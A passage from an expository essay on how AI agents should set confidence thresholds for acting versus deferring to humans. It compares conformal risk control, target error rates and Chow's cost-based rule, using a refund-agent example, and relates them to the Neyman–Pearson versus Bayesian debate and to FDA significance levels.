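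Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for losses between 0 and 1, a fixed list of m thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most the order of √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. A designer can subtract this margin from the target in advance, provided that the strictest threshold meets the lowered target. This does not work for a target of 5 percent with 1,000 cases, because the margin is larger than the target.

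*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) addresses selective risk directly by assigning each case a loss: 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct answer and α for a deferral. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. A case's loss can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, because deferring a correct answer changes its loss from 0 to α.

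The guarantee then depends on how stable the threshold is. If removing any one calibration case barely moves the threshold, the average loss can exceed the target only slightly. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90 percent, Angelopoulos estimated this excess at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90 percent with the uncorrected rule and just above it with the corrected one, while Learn then Test, with δ at 0.1, was much more conservative. Angelopoulos estimated the excess by resampling the calibration data and leaves proving the method's reliability to future work.

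The corollary that turns this into a statement about accuracy also seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the excess directly from the accuracy, but the excess is an average over all cases and should first be divided by the coverage. At 25 percent coverage, an excess of 0.006 would become 0.024, which is large compared with a target error rate of 5 percent.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) avoids the difficulty by splitting the decision in two. The confidence threshold is set to reach a chosen coverage, without looking at which answers were right. For each accepted case, the system then gives a set of possible labels, made large enough that it rarely misses the true one. Enlarging the set never increases the miss rate, so conformal risk control applies to this step. One version recalculates the threshold for each new case, and its guarantee holds on average. The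 other sets the threshold once, and its guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. On CIFAR-10, with a coverage of 70 percent and a risk limit of 10 percent, the fixed-threshold version missed the true label in about 9.6 percent of accepted cases and averaged about 2.5 labels per set.

Sets are useful to a doctor who wants a shortlist of diagnoses, but less useful to the refund agent, which can't act on a set containing both "pay" and "refuse".

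### How many checked cases a target needs

The best result a calibration set can show is no errors at all. The binomial bound then becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so the number of accepted cases needed to certify a target α is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95 percent confidence this is roughly 3/α.

| Target error rate | Error-free accepted cases needed at 95% confidence | Error-free accepted cases needed for the average guarantee |
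|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

The last column comes from conformal risk control, whose condition reduces to 1/(n + 1) ≤ α when the record has no errors. The column assumes that the shop decided in advance which cases the agent would accept.

These numbers count only accepted cases. At 25 percent coverage, the shop would have to collect about 1,200 requests to get 299 that the agent would settle. They also apply only to a single threshold chosen beforehand. If the shop divides δ among ten thresholds, it needs 528 accepted cases instead of 299. Even with a single threshold, one error among the accepted cases raises the number needed to certify 1 percent from 299 to 473.

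These are minimum figures, and a good agent can easily fail a test that uses them. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the target, has only a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 299 cases, so it would fail more than three times out of four. A designer who wants a good chance of certifying 1 percent needs either a much larger sample or an agent with an error rate far below 1 percent.

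For rare errors, the cost of checking becomes the main obstacle. Certifying an error rate of 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 checks, even if every decision is right. At 5 dollars a check, that would cost the shop about 150,000 dollars. Many agents will also have changed before that many of their decisions have been checked, so the evidence will be about the old version.

### When no threshold passes

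A search can fail because the agent misses the target error rate at every coverage, or because the sample is too small to show that the agent meets it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search fails for the second reason on the refund agent's 1,000 requests in the table. The agent's true selective risk is at most 5 percent at every cutoff up to 0.10, but when the search tries accepting 500 requests, then 250, then 125 and so on, each upper bound on the risk is above 5 percent.

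What happens next depends on the method. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm still returns the last threshold it tried, together with its bound. Here that threshold would accept a single request, and the bound on the error rate would be 99.5 percent if the agent got it right. A shop that used the threshold without checking the bound would have no useful guarantee. Learn then Test returns no threshold. Conformal risk control uses the strictest setting, which is safe only if that setting meets the target. Deferring every request does meet it when the loss counts only wrong actions.

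The shop should defer every request for now. It can still record what the agent would have done and compare this with the clerk's decision, so that the deferred requests add to the calibration set. But it shouldn't repeat the test at the full δ after every new batch until a threshold passes. Each attempt adds another chance of passing by luck, just as each extra threshold does, so the shop has to divide δ among the attempts.

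### What the guarantee covers

A certified error rate of 5 percent is an average over the accepted cases, so the rate for one group can be much higher. Suppose 90 percent of the accepted requests concern clothes, with an error rate of 2 percent, and the rest concern electronics, with an error rate of 30 percent. The overall rate is 4.8 percent, and the agent passes. If electronics grow to a fifth of the accepted requests, the overall rate rises to 7.6 percent, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* found the same weakness in language models answering multiple-choice questions. After a moderate shift in the mix of question groups, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the error limit in up to 47 percent of trials. Separate thresholds for subjects and difficulty levels removed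 the violations for two of the three models on one test, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

All of these guarantees assume at least exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new cases would be equally likely in any order. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) show how far coverage can fall when this assumption fails. They tested conformal prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. On familiar data, the intervals did so at least 94.6 percent of the time, but under severe shifts the average for the 11 methods that always gave an interval was between 40 and 75 percent.

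Finally, the guarantee covers only what the checkers counted as an error. If they mark a refund as correct whenever nobody complains, the guarantee applies to the rate of complaints, and customers seldom complain about being paid money they weren't owed. If they count every wrong refund as one error, a 480-euro mistake counts the same toward the 5 percent limit as a 24-euro mistake.

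## When do the two methods give the same threshold?

Franc and colleagues proved that cost-based and risk-constrained rules have the same form, although the literature often treats them as separate subjects. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, for example, files Chow's rule under "learning to reject" and rules with a target error rate or a target coverage under "selective prediction". Suppose the designer knows how common and how risky each kind of case is. Whether the designer minimises the total cost, maximises coverage under a limit on selective risk, or minimises selective risk while keeping coverage above a floor, the solution is a cutoff on the conditional risk, with a fixed probability of accepting cases exactly at the cutoff. The theorem holds for any system whose answers are already fixed, so the refund agent need not be the best possible agent.

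For every target error rate that restricts the system, some cost ratio would produce the same policy, but that ratio may be far from the one the designer would state, so the theorem does not make the three cutoffs equal.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Let c(x) be 1 if the system acts on case x and 0 if it defers, let α be the target risk, and let 𝔼 denote the average over all cases. Selective risk is 𝔼[c(x)r(x)] divided by 𝔼[c(x)], which is awkward because the policy affects both parts of the fraction. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, multiply out the denominator, and the problem becomes

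maximise 𝔼[c(x)], subject to 𝔼[c(x)(r(x) − α)] ≤ 0.

Each accepted case adds its risk minus the target error rate, r(x) − α, to a total that must not end above zero. With a 5 percent target, accepting a request with a risk of 0.02 lowers the total by 0.03, and accepting one with a risk of 0.08 raises it by 0.03.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on the limit and maximise

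𝔼[c(x)] − μ𝔼[c(x)(r(x) − α)] = 𝔼[c(x)(1 − μ(r(x) − α))].

This can be done one case at a time, by accepting every case for which 1 − μ(r(x) − α) is positive. That is the same as

r(x) < α + 1/μ.

The cutoff is therefore the target plus 1/μ, and it is above the target whenever some cases have a risk below the target. If there are no such cases, nothing offsets the errors from riskier cases, so the cutoff equals the target. If the system can accept every case and still meet the target, μ is zero and no cutoff is needed.

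To find μ, the designer accepts cases from lowest risk to highest until the average risk of the accepted cases reaches the target. With a 5 percent target, the refund agent's cutoff is 0.10, so 1/μ is 0.05 and μ is 20.

Chow's cutoff is D/L. The two methods agree when D/L = α + 1/μ, so the implied cost ratio of a target is

L/D = 1/(α + 1/μ).

With a floor on coverage, the cutoff equals the expected number of errors that one more deferral would avoid. Shekhar and colleagues recommend this kind of limit when nobody can put a precise cost on a deferral but reviewers can process only so many. If the clerk can take 500 of every 1,000 refund requests, the agent has to settle the other 500, and the cutoff is 0.10. One more deferral would then avoid a tenth of an error on average. At the shop's stated costs, that would save 10 dollars and use 5 dollars of the clerk's time, so the shop should pay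 for more clerk hours.

Tied cases require random choices only when the threshold is set by a limit, such as a target error rate. Suppose that 60 percent of requests have a risk of 0.02 and 40 percent a risk of 0.10. With a 5 percent target, accepting the safe requests leaves a margin of 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, and accepting all the risky ones would take up 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The agent can therefore accept nine-tenths of the risky requests and must choose them at random, so two customers with identical requests may get different treatment. Under Chow's rule, a case at the cutoff can go either way, because acting and deferring have the same expected loss. Franc and Prusa consider the effect of ties negligible in practice, since risks usually vary continuously. It could be larger for an agent that only states its confidence in round figures.

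### The refund agent under a 5 percent target

The 5 percent target gives a cutoff of 0.10, which would be right if a wrong refund cost 50 dollars, or 10 times the clerk's 5 dollars. The shop puts that cost at 100 dollars, a ratio of 20 to 1. At a cutoff of 0.10, the riskiest requests the agent accepts have an expected cost of almost 10 dollars each, and the clerk would have handled them for 5. These losses exactly cancel the agent's savings on the safest requests, so the shop does no better than by deferring everything.

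That is not a coincidence of the uniform distribution. If coverage is φ and selective risk is exactly α, the cost per request is

φ × α × L + (1 − φ) × D.

When α equals D/L, the first term is φ × D and the total is D, whatever the coverage, so the agent saves nothing compared with deferring every request. A shop could easily make the mistake of setting this target, reasoning that an error costs as much as twenty deferrals and so one error in twenty is tolerable. But D/L is the highest risk it should accept on any single request, so the average risk should be lower. The target that matches the shop's costs is 2.5 percent, the selective risk that results from a cutoff of 0.05.

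### How easy cases pay for risky ones

Now suppose the warehouse starts to scan every returned parcel, which makes half of the refund requests error-free. The other half still have risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.20. If the agent settles every request, it gets none of the first half wrong and 10 percent of the second half, or 5 percent overall. It can therefore meet the 5 percent target while acting on every request, including those with a one-in-five chance of error. The implied cost ratio has fallen from 10 to 5, even though a wrong refund and a clerk's time still cost the same.

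Chow's cutoff stays at 0.05. The agent settles the error-free half and a quarter of the rest, for a coverage of 62.5 percent, and the cost falls from 4.38 to 2.19 dollars a request. Under the target error rate, the cost remains 5 dollars even though half of the requests have become safe, because the agent now settles risky requests that it used to defer, and their errors cancel the whole gain.

Somebody could also cause such a change on purpose. If the shop sent the agent 1,000 trivial questions about delivery dates and 1,000 ordinary refund requests, the agent could settle all the refunds, get 100 of them wrong and still meet the target. Without the trivial questions, the target would have allowed 25 wrong refunds.

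When cases become harder, recalibrating lowers the cutoff. Suppose the safest fifth of the original requests disappear, so that risks run from 0.04 to 0.20. If the shop keeps its cutoff of 0.10, selective risk rises from 5 to 7 percent and the agent misses the target. If the shop recalibrates, the cutoff drops to 0.06 and the implied cost ratio rises to about 17. Whenever the mix of cases changes, a shop with a target has to accept either a selective risk that is off target or a different implied cost ratio.

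The violations reported in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* occurred because the threshold stayed the same when the mix of questions changed. The calibration questions were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard, but half of the test questions were hard. One model, Qwen3-4B, then had an average error rate of 9.9 percent under a limit of 10 percent, so almost half of the trials exceeded the limit. In that test, a question counted as hard if the model's own confidence in it was low. The threshold used the same confidence score, so the experiment's design might have caused the violations. But when another model's score determined which questions were hard, 31 to 39 percent of trials still exceeded the limit, depending on the model.

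Chow's cutoff still holds when the mix of cases changes, but only if the risk estimate for each case remains correct. In the same experiments, a new prompt asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. With the threshold from the old prompt, the error rate was 20.3 percent, twice the limit. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7 percent, but the share of questions answered fell from 67 to 36 percent. The confidence scores no longer meant the same thing under the new prompt, so anyone who compared them with D/L would have made the same kind of mistake.

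### Errors per request or errors per action

A limit can also apply to errors as a share of all requests received instead of actions taken. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the share of all requests marginal deployment risk and the share of actions selective deployment risk. The derivation for marginal risk is shorter because α drops out of the term multiplied by μ, which leaves a cutoff of 1/μ. If the shop allows errors on 2.5 percent of all requests, the original mix again gives a cutoff of 0.10. The multiplier μ is then 10, the same as the implied cost ratio, so one more permitted error would let the agent settle ten more requests.

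The table compares Chow's rule with three limits that all give a cutoff of 0.10 in the original mix. The first figure in each cell is for that mix, and the second is for the mix in which half the requests are error-free.

| Rule | Cutoff | Coverage | Errors per 1,000 requests | Cost per request (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, D/L = 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25% → 62.5% | 6 → 3 | 4.38 → 2.19 |
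| Errors on at most 5% of actions | 0.10 → 0.20 | 50% → 100% | 25 → 50 | 5.00 → 5.00 |
| Errors on at most 2.5% of requests | 0.10 → 0.14 | 50% → 85% | 25 → 25 | 5.00 → 3.23 |
| Coverage of at least 50% | 0.10 → 0 | 50% → 50% | 25 → 0 | 5.00 → 2.50 |

When easy cases arrive, the limit per request also loosens, but much less, because the number of permitted errors does not grow with the number of actions. The coverage floor becomes stricter because the agent can fill its quota with error-free requests.

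Bai and Jin recommend the limit per request for a designer with a fixed risk budget, and the limit per action for one who wants the system to act only on low-risk cases. The first recommendation seems right if the budget should grow with traffic. With the 1,000 trivial questions added, a limit of 2.5 percent of requests would permit 50 wrong refunds instead of 25. A shop that doesn't want this has to cap the number of wrong refunds directly, say at 25 a month. The second recommendation doesn't achieve its aim, because the limit per action only constrains the average risk. In the example above, only the limit per action lets the agent act on requests with a risk of 0.20. A designer who accepts only low-risk cases needs a cutoff on the risk of each case.

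"Errors per action" also has two meanings. Selective risk divides the expected number of errors by the expected number of actions, while Bai and Jin take the error share in each batch of cases and average over batches. Suppose the agent accepts 10 requests on a quiet day and gets all of them right, then accepts 90 on a busy day and gets 9 wrong. The two daily error shares average 5 percent, but the agent got 9 percent of all accepted requests wrong. The two figures converge as batches get larger. *Conformal Alignment* gives a reason for preferring the batch version. If every answer a system produces is wrong, selective risk is 100 percent at any threshold that lets the system act. The batch version counts a batch without actions as zero, so a system that rarely acts can still meet the target.

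### When deferrals differ in cost

The equivalence theorem counts every accepted case equally. But some requests take the clerk a minute and others half an hour, so D varies from case to case, and the shop would rather maximise the deferral costs it avoids than the number of requests it settles. Bai and Jin work out the best ranking for any such reward, assuming plenty of data. Under a limit on errors per request, the system should accept cases in order of r(x)/D(x), lowest first. Under a limit on errors per action, it should rank them by (r(x) − α)/D(x) instead.

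Chow's rule acts when r(x) × L is below D(x), so it ranks cases in the same order as the limit per request. The limit per action can reverse that order. Suppose one request has a risk of 0.04 and costs 1 dollar to defer to the clerk, while another has a risk of 0.08 and costs 10 dollars to defer. If L is 100 dollars, acting has an expected cost of 4 dollars on the first and 8 dollars on the second, so the agent should defer the first and settle the second. Under a 5 percent target, the agent always settles the first, because its low risk brings down the average, and settles the second only if the average stays within the target. No value of L would make Chow's rule settle the first and defer the second. When deferral costs differ, therefore, a target error rate may not correspond to any cost ratio.

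It is unclear how often this matters. Bai and Jin report that accounting for rewards seldom changed the ranking much in their real datasets, though it affected decisions in some of their simulations.

### Does a target avoid naming costs?

According to Franc and colleagues, one advantage of the target is that the designer need not define the cost of a deferral explicitly. But when deferrals cost the same, any target that restricts the system implies an exchange rate between errors and deferrals, even if their costs come in different units. Suppose a hospital's target for missed tumours leads to a cutoff of 0.02. Its system then behaves as if one missed tumour were as bad as 50 deferrals. If a radiologist needs ten minutes for each deferral, that is a little over eight hours of work. The hospital may find this figure absurd, but it can't work the figure out from the target alone.

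Even without data, the target α limits the implied cost ratio. The cutoff is never below the target, so the ratio is never above 1/α. A 1 percent target can't imply that an error is more than 100 times as bad as a deferral. A hospital that considers a missed tumour 1,000 times as bad as a deferral should therefore not use that target, whatever its mix of patients. To find the actual ratio, the hospital has to estimate the cutoff, and do so again whenever the mix changes.

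A designer may choose a target error rate for reasons unrelated to the trade-off between errors and abstentions, such as a contract that promises customers that rate. The implied ratio then describes how the system behaves rather than how much worse anyone thinks an error is than an abstention. It is still worth calculating because it shows how many more abstentions it would take to avoid one more error at that target.

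The target error rate has one advantage, a finite-sample guarantee that holds even if the risk estimates are poor. Chow's rule with estimated risks, known as a plug-in rule, has no such guarantee.

But a designer who knows the costs can also test a cost-based rule on checked decisions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies selective risk together with a measure of utility that adds the value of each accepted case and subtracts a cost for each abstention. The refund shop can use a simpler test. If it fixed the cutoff of 0.05 in advance, the 6 errors in 250 accepted requests again give an upper bound of 4.7 percent on selective risk. Coverage, which the shop can measure precisely without checking any decisions, is 25 percent. Errors then cost at most 0.25 × 0.047 × 100, or about 1.18 dollars a request, and deferrals cost 3.75 dollars.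 The total is at most 4.93 dollars, so the shop can be fairly confident that using the agent is cheaper than deferring everything, which would cost 5 dollars a request.

This dollar bound is only as accurate as the stated costs. If a wrong refund actually costs 200 dollars, the dollar bound rises to 6.10 dollars, while the bound on the error rate stays at 4.7 percent.

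## What does the dispute between Neyman–Pearson tests and Bayesian decisions show?

Statisticians have argued over much the same choice since the mid-twentieth century. In a Neyman–Pearson test, the designer caps the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the rate of the other. In a Bayesian decision, the designer weighs both kinds by their costs and by how often each situation arises. A well-known argument for the Bayesian side applies directly to target error rates, because it concerns people who use the same cap for different problems.

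### Two kinds of error

Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, uses the example of a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample from each batch before deciding whether to sell it. In a good batch 4 percent of the lamps are defective, and in a bad one 10 percent. The manufacturer starts from the hypothesis that the batch is good. Rejecting this hypothesis when it is true, and so withholding a good batch, is a type I error. Keeping it when it is false, and so selling a bad batch, is a type II error. Statisticians write α for the type I error rate and β for the type II error rate. (This α is different from the target risk, for which the same letter is common.)

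Birnbaum's rule is to sell the batch if fewer than 3 of 25 sampled lamps are defective. The table compares it with three similar rules. The last column assumes that 80 percent of batches are good, that withholding a good batch costs 1,000 dollars and that selling a bad one costs 4,000.

| Defective lamps allowed in the sample | Good batches withheld (α) | Bad batches sold (β) | Average loss per batch (dollars) |
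|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 7.2% | 569 |
| 1 | 26.4% | 27.1% | 428 |
| 2 (Birnbaum's rule) | 7.6% | 53.7% | 491 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 76.4% | 624 |

A manufacturer who wants α to be at most 10 percent and β as low as possible would choose Birnbaum's rule from this table, even though they would then sell more than half of the bad batches. To lower both rates at once, the manufacturer needs a larger sample.

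In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule has the lowest β for a given cap on α. Their lemma uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a sample result under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. Rejecting the first hypothesis after a given result raises α by that result's probability under the first hypothesis and lowers β by its probability under the second. The best rule therefore starts with the results that have the highest likelihood ratios and adds others in descending order until α reaches the cap. With the lamps, three defectives have a ratio of 3.8 and two have a ratio of 1.4, so the manufacturer's rule for withholding batches should include three defectives before it includes two.

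An agent can also go wrong in two ways, by acting on a wrong decision or by deferring a right one. If the starting hypothesis is that the decision is wrong, acting on a wrong decision is the type I error. The type I error rate is the share of wrong decisions that the agent acts on, while selective risk is the share of the decisions it acts on that are wrong. Of 1,000 refund requests, the refund agent would get 100 wrong if it acted on all of them. At a cutoff of 0.10 it acts on 25 of those 100, so its type I error rate is 25 percent. It acts on 500 requests in total, so its selective risk is only 5 percent. Somebody who asks for "at most 5 percent errors" should say which rate they mean.

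### Weighing both errors

As Birnbaum points out, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a family of best tests. For example, a researcher might be able to choose between error rates (α, β) of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01), and the Neyman–Pearson theory gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

Abraham Wald's decision theory, published in 1950, assigns a loss to each wrong decision. The losses alone don't settle the choice, because the average loss also depends on how often each hypothesis is true. A Bayesian adds prior probabilities, which express how likely each hypothesis is before the test. With priors g₁ and g₂ and losses L₁ and L₂, the expected loss is

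g₁L₁α + g₂L₂β,

and the rule that minimises it rejects the first hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is above

g₁L₁/(g₂L₂).

For the lamps, this threshold is (0.8 × 1,000)/(0.2 × 4,000), or 1. The manufacturer should withhold any batch with two or more defectives in the sample, which lowers the average loss from 491 to 428 dollars. The two methods set the threshold differently, but both apply it to the likelihood ratio, just as Chow's rule and a target error rate both apply a cutoff to the conditional risk.

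### The Lindley–Savage argument

Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley argued that anyone who chooses consistently among the best tests already behaves like a Bayesian. Birnbaum, who disagrees, sets out their argument formally.

It starts by assuming that only the two error rates matter, so that a point (α, β) represents each test.

The next premise is that at least two different tests are equally good. A test with error rates (0, 0) is better than one with (0, 0.1), which is better than one with (0.1, 0.1). If we gradually raise both rates from 0 to 0.1, we should reach a test that is as good as (0, 0.1), unless our preference changes abruptly for no reason.

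The last premise concerns mixtures. Suppose that tests P and P′ are equally good, and R is any third test. Then tossing a coin, fair or biased, to choose between P and R should be as good as tossing the same coin to choose between P′ and R. If the toss selects R, the researcher uses the same test in both cases. Otherwise the researcher uses P or P′, which are equally good.

On a graph of β against α, a mixture of two tests lies on the straight line between them. Birnbaum shows that, under the premises, equally good tests must then lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. Their common slope is the rate at which the researcher will trade one error for the other. A researcher who would accept two extra percentage points of β to remove one point of α must accept the same trade everywhere on the graph. A Bayesian for whom g₁L₁/(g₂L₂) equals 2 would make the same choices, and Savage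 concludes that a consistent researcher is a Bayesian, whether or not they thought they wanted to be.

A fixed significance level, the same cap on α in every experiment, breaks this rule. Suppose a laboratory runs two kinds of experiment equally often, with the same priors and losses. The effect it is looking for would be two standard errors in the small experiment and four in the large one, which has four times as much data. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, β is 36.1 percent in the small experiment and 0.9 percent in the large one. Relaxing the level slightly lowers β by 3.6 times the increase in α in the small experiment, but by only about a quarter of the increase in α in the large one.

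The laboratory should therefore raise the significance level in the small experiment and lower it in the large one. With levels of 8.55 and 1.45 percent, the average α is still 5 percent, but the average β falls from 18.5 to 14.9 percent.

### Two streams of tasks

The same inconsistency arises when an agent has a separate target error rate for each kind of work. Suppose it handles two streams of 1,000 tasks each. Risks are spread evenly from 0 to 0.20 in the first stream and from 0.04 to 0.20 in the second. The loss from an error is the same in both streams, as is the loss from a deferral. A 5 percent target in each stream gives cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.06.

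The agent then acts on a task with a risk of 0.09 in the first stream and defers one with a risk of 0.07 in the second. Deferring the first task and acting on the second would avoid 0.02 expected errors. Once no such swap is left, both streams have the same cutoff. The table compares the two policies at the same number of expected errors.

| | Separate 5% targets | Common cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, first stream | 0.10 | 0.080 |
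| Cutoff, second stream | 0.06 | 0.080 |
| Actions | 500 + 125 = 625 | 401 + 252 = 653 |
| Expected errors | 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 | 16.1 + 15.1 ≈ 31.25 |
| Selective risk, first stream | 5% | 4.0% |
| Selective risk, second stream | 5% | 6.0% |

The common cutoff gives 28 more actions for the same expected number of errors. The owner doesn't need to know L or D to get this improvement, only that each is the same in both streams. A single 5 percent target for both streams together would also give a common cutoff, about 0.084, with 697 actions and 35 errors.

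The common cutoff breaks the 5 percent limit in the second stream. If that stream belongs to a customer whose contract allows at most 5 percent errors, fewer errors in another customer's stream do not make up for that. But separate targets are not obviously fairer to individuals, because they can expose somebody in the first stream to a risk of almost 0.10, while nobody faces more than about 0.080 under the common cutoff.

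If error costs differ between the streams, the cutoffs should differ too. As long as deferrals cost the same, both streams should share a limit on r(x) × L. The separate targets would be right if an error in the second stream cost five-thirds as much as one in the first, because 0.10 × 3 equals 0.06 × 5. If an error in the first stream cost twice as much as one in the second, its cutoff should be half as high, and the targets would give the higher cutoff to the wrong stream. If deferral costs also differ, the shared limit should apply to r(x) × L/D. The 5 percent targets don't take any of these costs into account, so they can give the right pair of cutoffs only by chance.

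### Birnbaum's reply

Birnbaum accepts that the argument applies to literal decisions, such as selling a batch of lamps. A geneticist who "rejects" the hypothesis that two genes are on different chromosomes is instead reporting evidence, and its strength depends on the test's error rates. Birnbaum would read a rejection with rates of (0.01, 0.2) as very strong evidence and one with (0.5, 0.5) as worthless, since a coin toss has the same error rates.

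He then describes preferences that violate the premise about mixtures. In one genetic study, he is indifferent between tests with rates (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but would prefer a test with rates (0.05, 0.05) to either. The (0.05, 0.05) test is certain to give strong evidence one way or the other, while each of the others may give only weak evidence. In another study, where the rest of the genetic map is already certain, he would prefer either the (0.1, 0) or the (0, 0.1) test, because only they can give a conclusive answer.

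If the geneticist tossed a coin to choose between the tests with error rates (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the combined error rates would be (0.05, 0.05). The premise therefore requires him to value all three tests equally. Birnbaum replies that the geneticist knows which test the coin picked, and that this information, which the combined error rates leave out, affects the strength of the evidence.

Smith (1977) replies to Birnbaum in the same journal issue, in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*. He objects that Birnbaum has dropped the assumption that only the two error rates matter. Smith finds that assumption hard to defend anyway, because a borderline result and an overwhelming one can both be significant. The error rates describe a long series of tests, while how persuasive a single result is depends on its likelihood ratio. Selective risk likewise describes a series of predictions,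 and r(x) a single input.

Smith also doubts that the Neyman–Pearson theory is of much use for real decisions. Whether to use a new tomato fertiliser depends on whether it works, how much it increases the yield and what it costs. Smith normally assumes that the airport bus near his home will come, because he needs it only to go shopping. When a friend has a plane to catch, he allows at least an extra hour. The bus is equally reliable both times, but the consequences of its not coming are worse for someone with a plane to catch.

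An agent's choice to act or defer is a literal decision in Birnbaum's sense. The refund agent either pays the customer or gives the clerk more work. A verdict in a hospital audit is less clear-cut, since people with different purposes may later read it as evidence and want to know how often such verdicts are wrong. Birnbaum allows for mixed cases, such as a finding about linked genes that adds to scientific knowledge and also helps a couple decide whether to have another child. He treats these as two separate problems, even if the same rule solves both. The hospital can likewise publish the error rate of its audits for later readers and decide which verdicts to defer by comparing expected losses.

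So Birnbaum's distinction does not justify separate 5 percent targets for the two streams. But Birnbaum thinks a designer who has no accurate model of the decision, including its losses, may reasonably establish the evidence first and then use judgment. Many owners of agents are in that position, although even they can apply a common cutoff to both streams if they have no reason to think the losses differ.

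### Significance levels for drugs

Drug approval gives some idea of how much harm a fixed error rate can cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on randomised trials, which usually cap the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5 percent. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the caps that would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The cap was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

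*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. Half of the patients in a trial get the drug, and the rest get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, with an effect of one-eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing except cause side effects. Each possibility has a prior probability of 50 percent. The model then sets the number of patients and the significance level together.

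Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the losses in their model from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. For each disease, they added the number of deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave a severity of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula gave 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment. The loss per patient is the severity of the disease if an effective drug is rejected, and 0.07 if an ineffective one is approved. The model also includes the harm to trial patients who take an ineffective drug, and the longer delay for everyone else when a trial of an effective drug has more patients.

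With these losses, the regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if the probability that it works is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9 percent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58 percent. The significance levels differ even more because the optimal trials differ in size. The pancreatic cancer trial has 1,027 patients in each group, while the prostate cancer trial has 2,414, enough to make both errors rare. A regulator who always uses a 2.5 percent level ignores both the severity of the disease and the size of the trial.

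Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual trial design to the disease it would suit, much as one can work out the cost ratio implied by a target error rate. A trial with a 2.5 percent significance level and a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug would be optimal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is less than a third of the severity they assign to side effects.

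The exact levels are less certain than the general pattern. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same cost of side effects for every drug, although they suggest replacing it with data from earlier trials of each drug. The results are also sensitive to the prior. If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50, the optimal level rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, partly because the optimal trial becomes smaller. The regulator would then approve more than half of the drugs that have side effects and no benefit, which I doubt many regulators would defend in public.

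### Why regulators keep a fixed error rate

Montazerhodjat and Lo find regulators' caution understandable. These agencies have a mandate to protect the public, and some drugs with severe side effects have reached the market even under the present thresholds.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) favour Bayesian methods but acknowledge the concern that a favourable prior could bring optimistic assumptions into a trial. The company that designs the trial profits from approval, and the pancreatic cancer example shows how much ten percentage points in the prior can matter. A fixed cap on α requires no prior, so the company has one fewer input to adjust. Gelman and colleagues add that drug developers need predictable rules, and that opaque decisions are open to political pressure and lobbying. Inconsistent significance levels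 may therefore be acceptable if the regulator can't trust the people who supply the numbers.

In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that relaxes the requirement. According to Gelman and colleagues, companies must still control the type I error rate if their prior is noninformative, meaning it adds almost nothing to the data. A Bayesian analysis with such a prior works much like a traditional one, so Gelman and colleagues see no compelling reason to change the standard. With an informative prior, a company may use other criteria for success, including ones that weigh risks against benefits. The type I error rate is the error rate when the drug has no effect, which earlier evidence may already make implausible.

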